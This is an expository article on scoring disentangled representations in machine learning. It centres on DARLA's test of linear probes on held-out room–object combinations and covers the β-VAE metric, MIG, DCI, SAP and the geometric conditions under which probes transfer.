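# Testing a linear probe on unseen combinations of factors as a measure of disentanglement

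## Disentangled representations and how they are usually scored

In machine learning, a disentangled representation is a numerical description of data that keeps the causes of variation separate. Pictures of a room can differ in the room itself and in the object standing in it, and a disentangled representation records these two differences in separate places. Researchers have not settled on a way to score how well a neural network does this. One method that takes little computation, introduced by researchers at the AI company DeepMind in 2017, is to train a simple classifier on some pairings of room and object and then test it on the pairings left out. The method grew out of a particular kind of model and an earlier metric, and it is hard to judge without knowing something about both.

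### Two rooms and four objects

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) trained a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns to act from rewards) to pick up some objects and avoid others in a simulated three-dimensional world. The walls of the room were pink or green, and the objects were hats, cans, cakes and balloons. A factor is a property that varies across the data and has a label. The factors here are the room, which has two values, and the object, which has four. A combination is one value of each factor, so a hat in the pink room is one of eight combinations. The pictures also vary in other ways, such as the object's angle and distance, but *DARLA* scored only these two factors.

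Each picture, at 84 by 84 pixels and three colour channels, comes to about 21,000 numbers. An encoder is a network that turns it into a much shorter list, in this case 32 numbers. That list is the picture's representation, and each number in it is a latent. (Strictly, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent; scores normally use the mean.)

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on such representations while the encoder stays frozen. A probe for the object has four sets of weights, one per object. For each object, it multiplies every latent by its weight, then adds the results and a constant. It predicts the object with the highest total. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes on language models to predict properties of a sentence, such as its tense or sentiment. The probe is limited to weighted sums because a more powerful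 classifier could separate the factors itself, and we would then learn little about the encoder from its success.

### The β-VAE

DARLA's encoder came from a β-VAE, a model that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, had proposed shortly before. It is a variant of the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of an encoder and a decoder that redraws the picture from the latents. Training needs no labels. For a picture $x$ the encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over the latents $z$, the decoder assigns a probability $p(x|z)$ to the picture given the latents, and training maximises

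$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the encoder's output and a fixed reference $p(z)$, a normal distribution with independent coordinates. If the encoder's output matched the reference for every picture, the latents would carry no information about the picture. The penalty therefore discourages the latents from carrying information, and β sets how strongly. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE.

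The β-VAE's inventors hypothesised that a heavier penalty separates the factors because it limits how much information the latents can carry, which forces an efficient code. They reasoned that if the data have independent factors and the penalty favours independent latents, the efficient code gives each factor its own latent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, made this more exact by splitting the averaged penalty into three parts: the information the latents carry about which picture came in, the total correlation, which measures how strongly the latents depend on one another, and each latent's distance from its reference curve. They attribute the β-VAE's success to the penalty on total correlation. There is some evidence for this, since when they raised the weight on that part alone, their models reached higher disentanglement scores than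 β-VAEs at the same high β.

The first part of the penalty causes a problem because a high β also penalizes information worth keeping. Reconstruction error is measured over pixels, and a small object covers few of them, so when β is high enough, leaving the object out lowers the total loss. In DARLA, the decoder reconstructed rooms without their objects at the values of β needed to separate room from object. DARLA avoided this by comparing the original and reconstructed images in the feature space of a second network instead of pixel by pixel.

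Disentanglement therefore follows an inverted U as β rises, and the best value of β varies widely between datasets. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues used β = 4 for simple two-dimensional shapes and β = 250 for photographs of celebrities. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) prove that disentanglement declines in a simplified linear Gaussian model, where any β above 1 drives the mutual information between the latents and the factors to zero. The theorem cannot carry over literally to deep networks, since β = 4 worked well on the shapes, but it does identify the mechanism of the decline, which is that the latents lose information about the factors more than they become entangled.

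### One latent per factor, or one direction per factor

The word "disentangled" has two meanings, and much confusion about scores comes from mixing them up. In the first, used by Higgins and colleagues in the β-VAE paper, single latents respond to single factors and are relatively insensitive to the others. The DARLA paper loosens this slightly by allowing a group of latents per factor. Both versions require the factors to be separated along the encoder's own latents, which makes the representation axis-aligned. The second meaning requires only that each factor have its own direction or subspace in the representation, regardless of how individual latents respond.

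For example, suppose the only objects are the hat and the can, and an encoder has two latents, *a* and *b*. Latent *a* is +1 in the pink room and −1 in the green room, and *b* is +1 for a hat and −1 for a can. This code is perfectly axis-aligned. Rotating it by 30 degrees gives the latents *c* = 0.87*a* + 0.5*b* and *d* = −0.5*a* + 0.87*b*. Going from the green room to the pink one raises *c* by 1.73 and lowers *d* by 1, and replacing the can with the hat also changes both latents, so each latent depends on both factors. No information is lost, because the weighted sum 0.87*c* − 0.5*d* recovers *a*, and 0.5*c* + 0.87*d* recovers *b*. The rotated code is therefore entangled in the first sense but as good as the original in the second.

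In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) state the distinction formally. An encoder may recover the true factors up to reordering and rescaling (the axis-aligned case), or only up to an affine map $Az + b$ with $A$ invertible, in which case every latent may mix all the factors. They note that the usual linear-probe score for continuous factors, the share of variance explained ($R^2$), cannot distinguish these cases. Neither can the DARLA score, which does not change when the latents are rotated.

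The gap between the two meanings also appears in practice. Mueller and colleagues examined sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. Simple classifiers recovered every labelled concept almost perfectly from those features, but capturing a single concept generally took about ten of them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features identify the concepts up to a linear map, but do not provide one feature per concept. Which meaning matters depends on the use. Adjusting one latent to change one thing requires axis alignment, but using a linear classifier on top of the representation does not.

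### The β-VAE metric

The β-VAE paper also introduced a score, and the DARLA test is a substitute for it. With the rooms and objects, the score works as follows.

1. Pick one factor at random, say the room.
2. Draw two pictures that agree on that factor and vary freely in everything else: a hat and a cake, both in the pink room.
3. Encode both pictures and take the absolute difference between them, latent by latent.
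4. Repeat this for many pairs with the same factor fixed (the next pair may share the green room) and average the differences. The average is one data point, and its label is the factor from step 1.
5. Collect thousands of such points, train a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from the averaged differences, and report its accuracy on new points.

Suppose one latent holds the room as 0 or 1 and another holds the object as 0, 1, 2 or 3. When the room is fixed, the averaged differences are 0 for the room latent and about 1.25 for the object latent. When the object is fixed, they are about 0.5 and 0. A linear classifier easily separates these two cases. It predicts which factor was fixed, not the value of any factor, so it is not a linear probe in the sense above.

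On a synthetic set of 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, Higgins and colleagues report scores of 99.2% for the β-VAE and 61.6% for the ordinary VAE. Principal component analysis, a classical method that yields uncorrelated coordinates, scored 84.9%, and raw pixels 45.8%. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier version of the metric, in which one factor changed between two pictures, instead of staying fixed, and the classifier had to identify it. That paper already tested its version on combinations of factor values absent from the encoder's training data.

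Step 2 makes the metric demanding because it requires labels for the factors, control over sampling, and many pictures. Controlling the sampling takes either a simulator that can render any requested picture or a dataset complete enough to contain any requested match. In the protocol of *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a large comparison of models and metrics, each data point is an average over 64 pairs. With 10,000 points for training and 5,000 for testing, one score requires 1.92 million encodings. The DARLA test needs labels but no matched pairs.

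The metric is also a weaker check on axis alignment than its definition suggests. For the code turned by 30 degrees, the averaged differences for *c* and *d* are about 0.5 and 0.87 with the room fixed, and 0.87 and 0.5 with the object fixed. The classifier can easily separate the two cases, so the rotated code gets a perfect score. At 45 degrees, both differences are 0.71 in either case and accuracy drops to chance, although the two rotations do not differ in any important way. Chen and colleagues list the failure to detect axis alignment as a drawback of the metric. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, constructed codes for eight factors in which each latent was an equal blend of two of them, and the metric gave a perfect score. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, in *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, got 0.9967 from a code in which each of three latents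 copied one of two factors at random. Latents that mix factors can therefore score high on the β-VAE metric, and a high score on a proxy for it does not guarantee axis alignment either.

### MIG, DCI, SAP and IRS

Later metrics mostly drop the matched pairs and work from a table that records how much each latent reveals about each factor. The mutual information gap, or MIG, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, fills the table with mutual information, the amount by which knowing a latent reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each factor it takes the most informative latent, subtracts the value for the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy:

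$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

Here $v_k$ is the *k*-th of $K$ factors, $z_{j(k)}$ is the latent that shares the most information with it, and $H(v_k)$ is the entropy, the uncertainty about the factor before looking at any latent. With rooms and objects equally frequent, $H$ is 1 bit for the room and 2 bits for the object. MIG ranges from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second-highest mutual information makes MIG sensitive to rotation, since a rotated code spreads a factor's information over several latents and narrows the gap between the top two.

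DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, trains a predictor for each factor on the whole representation and measures how important each latent is to the prediction. It gives three scores: disentanglement (whether a latent matters for only one factor), completeness (whether a factor depends on only one latent) and informativeness (how accurate the predictions are). SAP, for separated attribute predictability, is computed like MIG but replaces mutual information with how well a single latent predicts the factor, and averages the gap between the best latent and the second best. The interventional robustness score (IRS) again uses controlled changes. It holds one factor fixed, alters the others, and records how far the latents assigned to the fixed factor move in the worst case.

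These scores can disagree even for axis-aligned codes. MIG and SAP require each factor to be encoded in one latent, whereas DCI disentanglement requires each latent to encode one factor but allows several latents to encode the same one. For example, a code may represent an angle by its sine and cosine, because a single number would jump at the full turn. Carbonneau and colleagues found that a code of this kind had a MIG of 0.0 and a DCI disentanglement of 1.0. Among the trained models in *From Core to Detail* (2026), one that spread each hue over a pair of latents scored below three VAEs on MIG but highest of all models on DCI.

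All four metrics date from 2018 and 2019 and were designed for toy images, but they are mostly still in use. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations of several kinds of data at once, reports DCI, MIG and SAP. *GDLAM* (2026) applies MIG and DCI to codes for robot movements, with seven factors such as the motion of the arm's tip and the state of the gripper. When recent work uses a score that fixes one factor, it is usually the FactorVAE metric, a 2018 revision of the β-VAE metric that looks for the single latent with the least variance. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) ranks image models by this metric and DCI, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses both along with MIG.

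Joshi and colleagues tested the measures now most common in work on recovering true factors, including DCI disentanglement and $R^2$, on artificial codes whose structure they knew in advance. Each measure failed in at least one ordinary setting. For example, DCI disentanglement stayed at its maximum for a code that had lost nine of its ten factors.

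## The room and object test, step by step

Higgins and colleagues describe the DARLA test in an appendix, where they call it the transfer metric. Held-out combination accuracy is a more descriptive name, because the score is a probe's accuracy on combinations of factors absent from its training data.

### The procedure

1. Train the encoder on unlabelled frames from the simulated world, then freeze it.
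2. Encode frames of rooms that hold a single object. Using only some of the eight combinations, fit one linear probe for the room (two classes) and one for the object (four classes).
3. Measure the accuracy of both probes on frames of the remaining combinations.

In the agent's task, each room held two kinds of object, such as hats and cans. The test instead uses rooms with only one kind, presumably because a frame showing both would have no single right answer for the object probe.

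Each probe is a softmax classifier, which turns its weighted sums into probabilities. For a representation $z$, the object probe gives object $k$ the probability

$$p(k|z) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j \cdot z + b_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constants $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label. With 32 latents as input, the object probe has 132 adjustable numbers and the room probe has 66. The two probes have to be separate because a single classifier with eight classes, one per combination, would get no examples of the held-out classes and learn never to predict them.

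The division into training and test combinations is called a split. The only one in the appendix is an example, which trains on (0,0), (0,3), (1,1) and (1,2), where the first number is the room and the second the object. The appendix has no key to the numbers. If they follow the order pink, green and hat, can, cake, balloon, the split looks like this:

| | Hat (0) | Can (1) | Cake (2) | Balloon (3) |
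|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pink room (0)** | train | test | test | train |
| **Green room (1)** | test | train | train | test |

Each object appears in only one room during training, but both rooms and all four objects appear, so neither probe has to predict a new label. Random guessing gets the room right 50% of the time, the object 25%, and both 12.5%. A probe can do worse than guessing if it has learned a rule that reverses on the held-out combinations.

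### Why the probe is small and the combinations are new

Higgins and colleagues describe the probe as having a low VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of yes/no classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that the family can produce every possible labelling of them. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. If the four points form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. For a linear classifier on $n$ numbers it is $n + 1$, which gives 33 for 32 latents. The same classifier on raw 84 by 84 colour frames would have a VC dimension of about 21,000, so the probe's VC dimension is low both because the probe is linear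 and because the representation is short.

A small probe cannot separate the factors itself, which is why Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier in 2016. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, also use only linear readouts. They point out that a powerful enough classifier could succeed by memorising, given any encoder that gives different inputs different representations.

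But even a small probe can memorize the answers. Its VC dimension of 33 is low compared with thousands of frames, but not with eight combinations. If all frames of a combination have nearly the same representation, the probe in effect sees eight points in a 32-dimensional space. A linear classifier can fit any labels to almost any arrangement of eight such points, so the probe could learn the answers by rote with almost any encoder.

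Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that an encoder may need to learn very little for a linear probe to succeed. They passed two factors through a fixed random transformation and then through a small neural network with random weights. Once the network's hidden layer was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the two factors almost perfectly. At small and moderate widths, the readout did worse on data unlike its training data, which distinguished the random network from a trained one. At large widths, the random network did nearly as well as the trained one on such data. So a test on unfamiliar data is more demanding than ordinary test accuracy (accuracy on new examples of familiar combinations), but this advantage shrinks as representations get wider, and DARLA's are narrow, with 32 latents.

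Higgins and colleagues already argued for generalising to new combinations of factors in the β-VAE paper, although their metric there does not test this directly. In their example of a small green apple, a classifier that relies on the object's shape should work equally well when the size or colour changes. The DARLA test checks this by changing the room and seeing whether the object probe still works.

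Suppose an encoder does not separate the factors and instead has eight latents, one per combination. The latent for "hat in the pink room" is 1 for those frames and 0 for all others, and the rest work the same way, so no latent represents hats in general. A probe trained on all eight combinations would still be right every time, because it could give a high "hat" weight to both hat latents.

We now train the object probe on the split in the table. The latent for "hat in the green room" is 0 in every training frame. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the latent it multiplies, so the weight on this latent keeps its starting value. When a hat in the green room appears at test time, this is the only active latent. The prediction then depends on the starting weights and the constants, so we should expect accuracy near chance. An encoder that records the object in separate latents from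 the room avoids this problem, because a hat produces the same object latents in either room.

### The encoder had already seen every combination

The held-out combinations are new only to the probes. DARLA's encoder was trained on every object in every room before anyone fitted a probe, so the score doesn't measure how well the encoder works on unfamiliar scenes.

Higgins and colleagues wanted the encoder to treat room and object as independent, so they deliberately gave it data in which the two were independent. Their 2016 experiment suggests what might have happened otherwise. They trained a VAE on pictures of an amoeba with four arms whose lengths were tied together in pairs. The pictures included every length of every arm, but never a long third arm with a short fourth. The network learned one latent for each pair of arms, plus a third that acted as a switch, instead of one for each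 arm. If hats had appeared only in pink rooms, the encoder might similarly have merged the hat with the pink walls, and a low score would then have reflected its training data more than its method of learning.

The same 2016 paper contains a harder test, in which some combinations were left out of the encoder's training. The training set was about 55% of the pictures of hearts, ovals and squares. It included all three shapes and all six sizes but, for example, no small squares. The models were then scored on the missing combinations with an early version of the β-VAE metric. A model with β = 4 did well, and one with β = 0 did significantly worse. This test requires the encoder to produce a sensible representation of a kind of picture that wasn't in its training set, whereas the DARLA test only requires it to represent familiar pictures in a way that a probe can generalize from. A high DARLA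 score is therefore no evidence that the encoder could handle a new pairing or a third room.

### The models

Higgins and colleagues compared two main encoders in this world, one disentangled and one entangled, which differ in β. Both pass each frame through four convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and then a layer of 256 units to produce the 32 latents. The frames came from an agent that avoided walls as it moved, because close-ups of walls would otherwise have dominated the data.

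A rough calculation shows how an ordinary β-VAE came to leave out the objects. An object of 12 by 12 pixels covers 2% of the frame. Recording which of four equally common objects is present takes 2 bits, or 1.39 nats (the unit used in the loss), and the penalty adds at least β times that to the loss. As β rises, this penalty grows, while the pixel error from leaving out the object stays the same. An encoder that left out the object would score 25% on objects, the chance level, however cleanly it recorded the room.

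The second network, whose features DARLA compares instead of pixels, is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to repair damaged images. Higgins and colleagues blanked out a random rectangle in each frame and trained the network to restore the original. They then froze it and trained the β-VAE to maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\,\lVert J(\hat{x}) - J(x)\rVert^2 - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

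where $x$ is the frame, $\hat{x}$ the β-VAE's reconstruction, and $J$ the part of the denoising autoencoder up to its last deconvolutional layer (a layer that builds the image back up from features). The hope was that filling in gaps would require features tied to the contents of the scene. The choice was empirical, since these targets worked best of those they tried.

The disentangled encoder used β = 1 and the entangled one used β = 0.1. Normally β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE, but with the new error term β only sets the balance between matching features and limiting information. Its values therefore cannot be compared between models that use this term and models that use pixel error. For a simulated robot arm, where pixel error worked, the disentangled encoder needed β = 175, and β = 1 gave the entangled one.

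The disentangled encoder used 20 of its 32 latents to store information about the frame, and the entangled one used all 32. Higgins and colleagues note that the disentangled encoder preserves less information. A higher score for it would therefore probably come from how the information is arranged. They also trained more encoders at other values of β to compare the score with the agents' rewards, but do not list those values.

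### What the description leaves out

The description is too short for anyone to reproduce the scores exactly. The most important omission is how the two accuracies are combined into one score. Suppose the room probe is right on 90% of held-out frames and the object probe on 50%. The average is 70%, but the share of frames on which both are right is between 40% and 50%. Guessing would give an average of 37.5% and get both right on 12.5% of frames. A score of 40% would therefore be barely better than chance if it is the average, but more than three times chance if it is the share of frames on which both probes are right.

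The appendix introduces its split with "e.g.", so the published scores may come from a different one, and there is no mention of repeating the test with other splits. Frames of the same combination tend to succeed or fail together, so with four held-out combinations the object accuracy may move in steps of about 25 points. Using more splits would help with this, but using more frames would not. There are six ways to train on two objects in one room and the other two in the other room, and running all six would take little computation once the encoder is trained.

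The number of labelled frames is also missing, and so is any information on whether the training and test frames showed the objects from similar angles and distances. The probes' input is unclear too. The agents' representation had 64 numbers per frame, two for each latent, which suggests that the agents received the spreads as well as the means, and the probes may have received the same. The appendix gives no learning rate, stopping rule or weight penalty for the probes. These settings help determine which weighting a probe learns, because many different weightings can fit four training combinations perfectly.

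### The two stated caveats

Higgins and colleagues caution that the score measures disentangling only "up to linearity", so a rotated code can score as well as an axis-aligned one. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) raises the same objection to the linear classifier in the β-VAE metric.

The other caveat is that the score covers only two factors. The disentangled encoder also represented the room's geometry and the object's size and rotation, and it could have mixed size with rotation without lowering its score. These other factors can still affect the score. If the frames show hats from many angles, the object probe has to recognise a hat from any of them, so an encoder that mixes the object's type with its rotation may well lose accuracy. The score therefore tests whether linear probes can identify the room and object while the other factors vary, but not whether those other factors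 are separate from one another.

Higgins and colleagues used the score despite these limits because it agreed closely with their visual inspection of the models. It also correlated with the agents' rewards in a new setting (r = 0.6).

### Similar tests since

No later paper seems to have reused the exact procedure, but several have tested probes on unseen combinations. The closest is by Uselis and colleagues, who test large pretrained vision models. They train linear probes on 10% of all combinations and test them on another 10%. They also settle some of what DARLA left open by fitting one classifier per factor and reporting the mean accuracy, including a network with random weights as a baseline, and repeating the analysis with training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%.

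Kutluozen and colleagues hold out half of the combinations of two factors, the same share as in DARLA's example. They cite a related measure from neuroscience, cross-condition generalisation performance, which tests whether a linear separation learned under some conditions also works under others. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses a non-linear probe instead. Pretrained encoders did better than a network trained from scratch, and all of them improved as the training combinations became more varied. A non-linear probe is more flexible than a linear one, so its success is weaker evidence about how the encoder arranges the factors.

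*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) comes closest to DARLA's original purpose because it uses the test to judge disentanglement. It compares a linear classifier with a small neural network on new combinations of shape and size. It also reports accuracy on a randomly chosen test set, which DARLA's procedure lacks. Accuracy on the new combinations was generally low, and the linear classifier almost never did better than guessing. The random test set helps explain such failures. If a probe fails only on new combinations, the encoder has recorded the factor in a form that does not carry over to them. Failure on both sets suggests that the information is missing or that a linear probe cannot reach it.

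## What geometry a high score reveals

A probe that identifies the object correctly in held-out combinations has learned a rule that still works when the room changes. Whether training can find such a rule depends on where the encoder places the combinations relative to one another. We can work this out exactly for two factors with two values each.

### Four vectors

Suppose the only objects are the hat and the can. Let $s$ be +1 for a hat and −1 for a can, and let $c$ be +1 in the pink room and −1 in the green one. Frames of one combination differ in angle and distance, so their representations form a cloud. We can write the centre of each cloud as

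$$\mu(s,c) = m + s\,a + c\,b + sc\,d.$$

Any four centres have exactly one description of this kind, because each of the vectors is a signed average of the centres.

- $m$ is the average of all four, and carries no information about either factor.
- $a$ is half the difference between hats and cans, averaged over the two rooms.
- $b$ is half the difference between the pink room and the green one, averaged over the two objects.
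- $d$ is the interaction, which makes the difference between hats and cans depend on the room.

Replacing a can with a hat shifts the mean representation by $2(a+d)$ in the pink room and by $2(a-d)$ in the green one. If $d$ is zero, the shift is the same in both rooms and the representation is additive, meaning that it is the sum of a vector for the object, a vector for the room and the constant $m$. The axis-aligned code for rooms and objects described earlier is additive, and so is its rotation by 30 degrees. A code with a separate latent for each combination is not additive. Its interaction vector $d$ is perpendicular to the object vector $a$ and has the same length, 0.5.

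### How far a direction carries over

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use this decomposition to study how neural networks come to represent concepts as consistent directions. Suppose we train the object probe on the pink room only and test it in the green one. (DARLA's split is less tidy, since each object appears in only one room during training.) If the clouds are equally wide in all directions, the probe's weights point from the cans to the hats, along $a+d$. In the green room the hats lie from the cans along $a-d$. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is the alignment:

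$$\text{alignment} = \frac{(a+d)\cdot(a-d)}{|a+d|\,|a-d|} = \frac{|a|^2-|d|^2}{|a+d|\,|a-d|}.$$

When $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular, both lengths in the denominator equal $\sqrt{|a|^2+|d|^2}$, and the alignment is $(|a|^2-|d|^2)/(|a|^2+|d|^2)$. The alignment is 1 for an additive representation and 0 when $a$ and $d$ are equally long, as happens when each combination has its own latent. If $d$ is longer than $a$, the alignment is negative, so the rule learned in one room points the wrong way in the other.

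Yang and colleagues turn the alignment into an error rate. Let $u$ be the difference between the two class means in the new room, and $\sigma$ the spread of each cloud along the probe's direction. Then

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|u|\cdot\text{alignment}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The product $|u|\cdot\text{alignment}$ is the distance between the class means as measured along the probe's direction. Each mean lies half that distance from the boundary, and the probe makes an error when noise carries a frame across. In a small network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data, the formula followed the measured error closely.

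For example, let $|a|=2$, $|d|=1$ and $\sigma=1$, with $a$ and $d$ perpendicular. The alignment is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, and $|u|$ is $2\sqrt{5}$, or 4.47. In the pink room, where the alignment of the probe with the true direction is 1, the error is Φ(−2.24), about 1.3%. In the green room it is Φ(−1.34), about 9%. Changing only the length of $d$ gives these results:

| Length of $d$ | Alignment | Error in the trained room | Error in the new room |
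|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 3 | −0.38 | 0.02% | 92% |

A stronger interaction moves hats and cans further apart within each room, so accuracy rises in the trained room and falls in the new one. If we trained the probe on both rooms, we still couldn't detect the problem from ordinary test accuracy. If $b$ is also perpendicular to $a$, that probe learns the direction $a$, and its error is 2.3% in every row of the table.

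### A shifted threshold

The formula re-centres the test data by subtracting the midpoint between the new room's two class means from every representation, which limits how well it applies to a test like DARLA's. An ordinary probe keeps the constant it learned in the old room, so it can fail even when the alignment is perfect.

In an additive representation with $|a|=2$, $d=0$ and $\sigma=1$, $b$ could have a component of 1.5 along $a$ if one latent tracked brightness, with hats brighter than cans and the pink room brighter than the green one. Measured along $a$ from the overall mean, hats in the pink room would then average 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 and cans 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the probe's threshold would be halfway between them, at 1.5. In the green room, hats would average −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 and cans −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. Both averages are below the threshold, so the probe would classify nearly every can correctly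 but only 16% of the hats. Its accuracy would be about 58%, whereas the formula predicts 97.7%.

More generally, let $x$ be half the distance between the new room's class means along the probe's direction (negative if the order reverses), and $\delta$ the distance the midpoint has moved. With equal numbers of hats and cans,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\delta}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{x+\delta}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

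In the example, $x$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 3. As long as $x$ is positive, the accuracy stays at or above 50% however large $\delta$ is. A score clearly below chance therefore suggests negative alignment, at least for two classes with similar noise, whereas a score near chance could come from either failure. We can tell the two failures apart by re-centring the test data and measuring again. If the test set has equal numbers of hats and cans, re-centring needs no labels, because the midpoint is the average of all frames from the new room. The DARLA paper does not mention re-centring.

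The representation can still contain accurate information about the object when the threshold shifts. Suppose $b$ has length 3 and makes an angle of 60 degrees with $a$. A probe that reads along a direction perpendicular to $b$ is unaffected by the room, and its error is only about 4%. But training a probe in a single room doesn't steer it toward that direction, because the training data doesn't include the effect of changing the room.

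A probe trained in one room works in the other only if $d$ is short compared with $a$ and $b$ has little component along the direction the probe learns. That direction is $a+d$, so when there is an interaction, $b$ can shift the threshold even if it is perpendicular to $a$, provided it has a component along $d$. Rotating the latents doesn't change these lengths and angles, so it doesn't affect the score.

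### Where alignment comes from

A network need not start with aligned directions. Yang and colleagues solve the training of a simplified network exactly: it has no nonlinearities, its output layer is always optimal for the current representation, and the four vectors are perpendicular. Write $\nu$ for the ratio $|d|^2/|a|^2$, with $\nu_x$ for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the targets, the outputs that the network is trained to produce. At the end of training of a network with one hidden layer, the alignment is

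$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

In one of their simulations, $\nu_x$ is 0.39 and $\nu_y$ is 0.08, so the alignment is 0.44 in the inputs and 0.85 in the targets. The network's alignment ends at 0.70. If the targets are just the labels of the two factors, $\nu_y$ is zero and the network's alignment becomes perfect, however tangled the inputs are.

An autoencoder's targets are its own inputs, so $\nu_x=\nu_y$ and the formula gives the alignment of the inputs. Reconstruction alone would therefore not improve alignment in this simplified setting. Any improvement would have to come from the β-VAE's penalty or its nonlinear layers, which the theory doesn't cover.

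More layers increase alignment if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. As predicted, alignment was higher in deeper networks and in later layers. But in one network trained on the same kind of pictures, alignment did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

Nonlinearities hinder alignment. Each layer of an ordinary network computes weighted sums and passes them through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide layers, two families of such functions, including ReLU, cannot increase alignment. With ReLU, the result of training also depends more on the inputs. Even when the targets contain no interaction, alignment becomes perfect only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the factor's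 own vector.

If nonlinearities weaken alignment, removing one should help a probe. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, using 18 bilingual concepts. For example, the English–Spanish concept consisted of 80 word pairs such as "water" and "agua". They trained a probe on 40 pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested it on the other 40, so each test word combined a familiar language with an unfamiliar meaning. Then they replaced the nonlinearity in the last block's feed-forward layer with a linear function and repeated the test.

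Average alignment rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and this result is convincing because alignment increased for every concept. The gain in average probe accuracy, from 0.944 to 0.953, is tiny. Each test set has 80 words, so the gain is less than one word per concept. Accuracy fell for only one of the 18 concepts, French–Spanish, from 0.850 to 0.838, a difference of one word.

A probe can reach 94% with an alignment of 0.2 because the alignment is the average cosine between the differences for two single word pairs, whereas the probe learned from 40 pairs at once. Averaging many differences cancels much of the interaction. If all the differences have equal length and a pairwise cosine of 0.207, the average of 40 of them has a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one. A probe trained on many contexts can therefore do well even when the directions match poorly from one context to the next.

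### Does success require an additive representation?

The examples so far show what score a given geometry produces. Uselis and colleagues instead ask what geometry an encoder must have if probes trained on some combinations always work on the rest. They require three things of the encoder and its probes.

- *Divisibility*: for every combination of factor values, the probes assign that combination to some region of the representation space.
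- *Transferability*: whichever permitted set of combinations we train on, the probes classify every combination correctly.
- *Stability*: whichever permitted set we train on, the probes give the same probabilities.

Transferability implies divisibility, and it is the only one of the three that resembles what held-out combination accuracy measures. But a transferable representation need not be additive. Suppose $|a|=|b|=2$ and $|d|=1$, all three vectors are perpendicular, and there is no noise. We train a maximum-margin probe, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, on any three of the four combinations. It classifies the fourth correctly, though the fourth is only a third as far from the boundary as the others. This holds for both factors, so the encoder gets a perfect score on every such split even though its interaction vector is half as long as each factor's vector.

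This encoder fails the stability requirement because the probe's direction changes with the combination we leave out. Uselis and colleagues prove that if stability is also required and each factor has two values, the representation must be additive and the factors' directions must be perpendicular. In their theorem, each permitted training set consists of one combination, the anchor, and the combinations that differ from it in exactly one factor. The theorem also holds if the permitted sets are all those with one more than half of the combinations. The proof uses the known result that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the maximum-margin direction, which runs along the shortest line between the two classes.

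1. In such a set, only one combination has the changed value of a given factor, say the object. Being alone in its class, it must lie exactly on the edge of the gap.
2. By stability, every permitted set gives the same object probe. Each combination is alone in its class in one of these sets, so every combination lies exactly on the edge of the gap. The object probe's output therefore depends on the object and on nothing else.
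3. Comparing the set around one anchor with the set around the same anchor with a different object shows that the shortest line between the classes joins two combinations that differ only in the object. This line always has the same length and direction, so changing the object always shifts the representation by the same vector, and the representation is additive.
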